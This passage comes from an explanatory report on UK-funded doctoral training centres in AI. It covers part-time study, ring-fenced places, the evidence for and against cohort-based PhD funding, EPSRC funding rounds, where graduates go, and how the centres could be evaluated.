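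Part-time study matters to disabled people, carers and anyone who cannot give up a job. In its guidance for the 2023 call, UKRI said it wanted most students to be full-time and would allow others "on a case-by-case basis". By May it was telling bidders that every centre must offer both full-time and part-time study. Part-time students have to study at least half-time and join in with their cohort, including the taught courses in the first year. Money is still an obstacle, because UKRI sets the minimum stipend for full-time study. A half-time student on a proportionate share would get about £10,900 a year. UKRI has not published how many students in the AI centres study part-time.

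### The objection to ring-fenced places

Some critics think research funders already do too much to promote diversity. In December 2025 Lord Young of Acton, director of the Free Speech Union, asked in the Lords whether any UKRI-funded grants for university study were closed to white or Asian applicants. Vallance replied that no training grant excluded them entirely. Universities and other research organisations reserve about 1% of UKRI studentships for underrepresented groups, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025). UKRI grants support about 27,000 PhD students, so that would be roughly 270 people.

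Nobody in the exchange mentioned an AI centre, and Young's example was a postdoctoral job rather than a PhD place. Vallance took him to mean a scheme at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in which two of 128 posts were intended to increase the number of black scientists. Viscount Camrose, by then in opposition, warned that people would lose confidence in British science if funders seemed to reward anything other than quality and impact. Vallance agreed that excellence came first but said that earlier schemes had improved the quality of black scientists' applications.

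## Do the centres work better than other ways of funding PhDs, and do graduates stay?

Supporters of doctoral centres believe students learn more by training in a group than by working alone with a supervisor. British scientists have argued about this since 2009, when EPSRC set up its first large network of centres. Most of the evidence comes from that network or from social science, because the AI centres are newer and UKRI has published little about their results.

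### The case for centres

*Eyes front in the 'top-down' centres* (Howgego and Jump, 2012) reported the views of several people who ran centres, three years into EPSRC's programme. Adrian Sutton of Imperial said centres tried to give students a political and social awareness that employers often found lacking in other PhD graduates, and that companies were already "lining up" to hire his students. Alwyn Seeds of UCL said his students were publishing important papers in their first year, which was unusual. An independent review had just found that most centres were making at least good progress and that the model attracted substantial money from industry.

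Alison Rodger, who directed a centre at Warwick, preferred the model for interdisciplinary projects because it helped create communities of researchers. She accepted that students on such projects would "never have the depth" of those doing a conventional PhD.

Her argument suits the AI centres, since UKRI required those in the second round to apply AI to a particular area. In July 2022 representatives of the 16 first-round centres met UKRI to discuss what they had learned. According to UKRI's notes, they said that students with applied projects often found new solutions for groups outside AI, and that lasting collaborations followed. They also found that having two supervisors from different disciplines helped if both took an active part. But they saw a risk that students would lose core AI skills in a push for multidisciplinary research "for the sake of it".

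Partner money is another argument for centres, although other kinds of PhD funding attract it too. Under the rules described in EPSRC's (2021) review of its doctoral funding, a company could pay up to half the cost of a studentship on a flexible doctoral grant, or the whole cost in a centre. A third scheme, Industrial CASE, let companies define the project and choose the university. But centres involve partners more deeply, because EPSRC expects companies to help with training and running the centre.

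### What would replace them?

EPSRC used to fund project studentships, which let academics recruit PhD students for their own exploratory research. It scrapped these to make way for centres. According to Howgego and Jump, Parliament heard in 2011 that, as a result, EPSRC would fund 1,000 fewer students in 2011–12 than the year before.

Some critics would like to move money from centres to responsive mode, but under EPSRC's current rules the money would pay mainly for research staff. EPSRC's *Costs you can apply for* lists salaries, travel, equipment and consumables. It has no heading for PhD stipends or fees, though it does not explicitly ban them. When EPSRC wanted PhD students in the new AI labs, it offered a separate training grant alongside the research grant, as UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* sets out.

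The Science and Technology Facilities Council, which funds astronomy and particle physics, allows a studentship on a research grant if the student's project is closely tied to the research, according to its *Staff and investigator costs*. EPSRC could presumably do the same, but until it does, the realistic alternative to an AI centre is the flexible doctoral grant.

Just over 40 universities receive a flexible grant from EPSRC, far more than lead an AI centre. But EPSRC calculates the grants, usually every two years, from the research funding each university already holds, which favours those that already win a lot of EPSRC money. A newer university such as Lincoln might therefore get more from winning a single centre than from a larger national budget for flexible grants.

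Supervisors largely determine what training a student gets on a flexible grant, whereas a director and a management team plan much of it in a centre. Flexible grants that are big enough can still support cohorts. When the arts and humanities council began spreading its studentships evenly between universities, critics quoted by Times Higher Education feared that cohorts would become too small to justify extra training and pastoral support.

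### The case against centres

Tony Barrett, a chemist at Imperial, led a campaign called Science for the Future, which delivered a coffin to Downing Street in 2012 to mark the "death of British science". He objected to the loss of project studentships and to EPSRC's choice of themes for its centres, which he compared to state control in 1970s East Germany. He also called the time students spent on soft skills an appalling waste of their talent.

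The complaint about themes applies to the AI centres, especially in the second round. An academic whose subject fell outside the areas that UKRI set could not recruit through an AI centre and had to compete for the university's flexible places. However, those areas were broad, and universities devised the centres themselves.

Centres may also cost more. Sutton, who supported them, estimated that a centre PhD cost 60% more than a traditional one. Paying for four years instead of three would account for about half of that. The gap seems to have narrowed since. EPSRC found that, from 2015, centres and flexible grants each accounted for about 45% of its doctoral spending and about 45% of its students. By then, the average flexible studentship had grown to just over three and a half years. These figures exclude spending by universities and companies, and EPSRC did not calculate the AI centres'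 costs separately.

Students outside the centres told Howgego and Jump that they felt like second-class citizens. Sutton thought that good practice was spreading beyond the centres. Rodger was less sure, because spreading it at Warwick had taken a great deal of her own effort. At the 2022 meeting of AI centres, someone was still asking how to manage the "very different experiences" of students inside and outside them.

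Students in a centre may get more choice of project. At many EPSRC centres they can try two short projects before settling on one for the PhD, according to Physics World's *‘Dismay’ as cuts hit major UK PhD training programme*. But they often have less choice of courses. In EPSRC's 2021 review, students who could choose their own training were happier with it, while those with fixed requirements found them restrictive.

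Some AI centres begin with a year of master's-level study, and representatives said that some students treated that year as a top-up to their degree rather than the start of a PhD. Others cared mainly about publishing and lost enthusiasm for the rest of the training. A few centres responded by replacing lectures with assessed journal clubs, in which students discuss recent papers.

### What the reviews found

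EPSRC's 2021 review is the broadest study of EPSRC PhD funding, but the review's design was not suited to finding out which funding route works best. EPSRC held workshops with academics, businesses and representative bodies, commissioned student focus groups and a literature review, and analysed its own records and national student data. It concluded that people thought well of the existing schemes and that it should keep a mixture of them.

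EPSRC split few of its results by scheme, and those do not show that centres work better. About 75% of its students submitted a thesis, and centre students were marginally less likely to do so than students on flexible grants. Anecdotally, some centre students had left early for jobs with partner companies. However, centre students had begun to finish faster. The first AI centre students started a few months before EPSRC launched the review in February 2020, so the results do not include their outcomes.

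EPSRC also compared PhD funding with research grants. It counted about 20 publications for every £1 million spent on stipends and fees, against about 85 for the same spending on research staff. But PhD students are still learning to do research and usually work on individual projects. The PhD figure also combines centres with flexible grants, so it can't show which of those two works better.

Reviewers of the social science centres also lacked data. A committee led by Richard Bartholomew, a research consultant, took evidence from students, learned societies, outside partners, and universities with and without centres. It praised the training but said it was too early for "very robust conclusions", according to Times Higher Education. Studentships had risen by almost 20% since the centres opened, but most of the extra money came from universities' own budgets, which left less for other research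 and teaching. The share of collaborations involving private companies fell from 32% to 14% in two years.

Universities may have taken some of their contribution to the second round of AI centres from money that would have funded other PhD places. If so, that money did not increase the total number of students.

Richard Budd of Liverpool Hope University co-wrote a more critical report on the social science centres, based on completion rates and interviews with staff and students. He and his colleagues found no evidence that students in the centres had a better training experience. Budd told Times Higher Education that there were about 230 training centres and "no real evidence that this is the best approach". He was not talking about AI, and he thought centres were a good idea in principle. The ESRC replied that it had encouraged later bidders to include strong groups wherever they were,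 which addressed his concern about access but not his concern about the lack of evidence.

### What happens when a bid for renewal fails?

A centre that fails to win another grant can support its existing students until they finish, but has no UKRI money for new ones. It may then lose its courses, staff and links with companies, even if it has done well. A flexible grant is safer because a university's allocation rises or falls with its research funding instead of depending on one competition.

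EPSRC decided its 2018 competition in February 2019, and Physics World found that 80 of the 115 existing centres would get no further funding. Two years earlier, EPSRC had reviewed all 115 and given 44 of them its top rating, "good". It renewed only 16 of those 44, but also renewed two centres with the lowest rating. Paul Conway, whose top-rated centre at Loughborough lost its funding, said he had received no explanation.

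EPSRC renewed top-rated centres somewhat more often than the rest (36% against 27%), although some centres may not have applied. A spokesperson said that EPSRC had deliberately judged new and existing centres by the same criteria, to encourage bids in new areas. That policy is defensible, but it means that a good record does little to help a centre win renewal.

UKRI took the same approach to the AI centres in 2023, and most of the universities that led first-round centres now lead none. Before the results, representatives had told UKRI that centre managers had few prospects for promotion and often left, taking their knowledge with them. Uncertainty about renewal probably made this worse.

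EPSRC planned to cut its centres from 75 to "about 40" in its next competition, which would have meant about 1,750 fewer studentships over five years, according to Times Higher Education's *Hundreds of science PhDs face axe as doctoral centres shuttered* (2023). Sarah Spurgeon, an engineer at UCL, called it "a huge cut". UKRI replied that EPSRC was assuming level funding while the cost of each student rose.

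In the end EPSRC found another £135 million and funded 65 centres. The table covers the three most recent rounds of its programme and excludes UKRI's AI centres. The figures for 2013 and 2018 come from Physics World, those for the 2023 plan from Times Higher Education, and those for the 2023 outcome from UKRI's *EPSRC Centres for Doctoral Training exercise 2023*.

| Round | Centres | EPSRC money | Students |
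|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 115 | £500 million | over 7,000 |
| 2018 | 75 | £446 million | about 4,600 |
| 2023, as planned | about 40 | up to £324 million | about 2,000 (estimate) |
| 2023, as funded | 65 | £479 million | over 4,000 |

Student numbers have fallen by about 5% since 2018, or roughly 230 people. In November 2024, eight months after the results, Lord Patel (2024) was still using figures from the old plan when he told the Lords that the number of centres would fall from 75 to 40, with some 1,750 fewer funded places. Places were falling, but by far less than he said.

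AI was the exception to this decline. In 2019 EPSRC answered complaints about its shrinking programme by pointing to UKRI's extra money for the first AI centres, though this may not have reassured the people who ran discontinued centres in other subjects.

### Where do graduates go?

Graduates can leave academia but stay in the UK, for example by joining a drug company in Cambridge. They can also stay in academia but move abroad, for example to a research post in Switzerland.

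The most detailed figures from an AI centre come from Edinburgh's first-round centre in biomedical AI. In autumn 2025, 42% of its graduates were working in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare, according to AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations*. The centre did not give the number of graduates or say how many were abroad, but the percentages would fit a group of just 19. The employers it named include the NHS, AstraZeneca and EPFL, a Swiss university, but no large technology company.

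One small centre cannot represent the other 15, and graduates in biomedical AI may have different options from those who build language models. The Bath centre, ART-AI, has also reported that its graduates work in both industry and academia. Its first students submitted their theses only in 2023–24, according to the centre, so it is too soon to know much about their careers.

EPSRC has better data on its PhD graduates as a whole. Six months after graduating, 42% worked in industry, compared with 20% of all engineering and physical science PhD graduates in the UK, and 34% worked in universities, compared with 42%. EPSRC thought that students' contact with companies might explain part of the difference. It did not separate graduates of centres from those funded by flexible grants, or large technology companies from other employers.

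Graduates who move to industry often seem to leave research as well. Only about 14% of the EPSRC graduates in industry had jobs that EPSRC could identify as research or closely related to it, compared with 65% of those in universities. The true figure for industry is probably higher, because EPSRC did not count ambiguous job titles as research. Most of the graduates in industry still worked in science or technology.

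From the start, one of the AI programme's aims was to supply companies with skilled graduates. When UKRI announced the first round, its chief executive, Mark Walport, said the country needed "researchers, business leaders and entrepreneurs" with new skills, Times Higher Education reported. By that standard, a graduate who takes a job at a British AI company is a success. Universities still need some graduates to stay and supervise the next students.

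The programme is harder to defend if graduates leave the UK, because ministers created it partly out of fear that other countries would lure talent away. EPSRC's location figures cover only moves between British regions. An unnamed vice-chancellor told Times Higher Education in 2023 that most international students would go home or elsewhere after their PhDs, while Patel said that talented ones were keen to stay if visa rules let them, but neither gave figures.

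### Has anyone evaluated the AI centres?

Neither UKRI nor DSIT appears to have published an evaluation of the AI centres, but the government has evaluated other AI training it launched around the same time. Its *IMAI Evaluation Report* covers industry-funded master's degrees and draws mainly on interviews and other feedback. The Office for Students, England's university regulator, has commissioned a longer study of AI conversion courses for graduates of other subjects. The study includes graduates' later employment, according to the regulator's *AI and data science PG conversion course programme third interim evaluation*.

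EPSRC held workshops in autumn 2025 to check progress on the 2021 review of its doctoral funding, which had recommended, among other things, better evidence of where graduates go. In April 2026 it promised an update and an action plan by the end of the year, according to UKRI's *EPSRC doctoral education review*.

UKRI's record of the July 2022 meeting is the fullest account so far of how the AI centres work. Besides their difficulties with courses and managers, representatives said that some companies broke commitments and that centres had no way to enforce them. Disputes over intellectual property made placements hard to arrange. After the pandemic, many students wanted to work from home, which weakened the cohorts. Some supervisors had never really accepted training students as a group.

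These people ran the centres and could bid for more money the following year, so their praise for the model deserves some caution. Their complaints are more convincing, particularly those about cohorts and companies, which are supposed to be the main advantages of a centre. But the notes do not show how many centres had each problem, or whether students on flexible grants did any better.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

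A fair test would compare similar people who trained by different routes. Comparing AI centre graduates with other AI PhD graduates would not be enough, because the centres may attract stronger applicants. When Rodger tried to gather evidence in favour of centres, she found it "just about impossible to work out what the control group is".

The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, came closer to answering this with a four-year neuroscience PhD at UCL in the 1990s that resembled a centre. It compared students who accepted a place with those who were offered one but chose a conventional PhD. Nine years after starting, the first group had published twice as many papers. Both groups had been offered places, so ability is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But people who choose a longer course may be keener on research, and the extra year may have helped more than the group training did.

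UKRI could try something similar by following applicants who narrowly missed a place in an AI centre and took a PhD in the same subject on a flexible grant. It could then compare them with the centre's students on how many finished, what research they produced and whether they were working in the UK five years later. It would need to exclude students on flexible grants who also took part in a centre's activities. EPSRC's newest centres can let such students attend occasional activities as "aligned" students, according to UKRI (2025), and the first-round AI centres had asked UKRI to simplify its rules on them.

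Measuring the programme's effect on national capacity would require comparing universities. UKRI could count AI PhD students before and after 2023 at the universities behind the 12 winning bids and the 20 rejected at the final stage. If the unsuccessful universities found other money and trained just as many people, the programme added less than its own totals suggest. The comparison would have to allow for other public funding. King's, for example, lost its AI bid but won an EPSRC centre in data-driven healthcare the following March.
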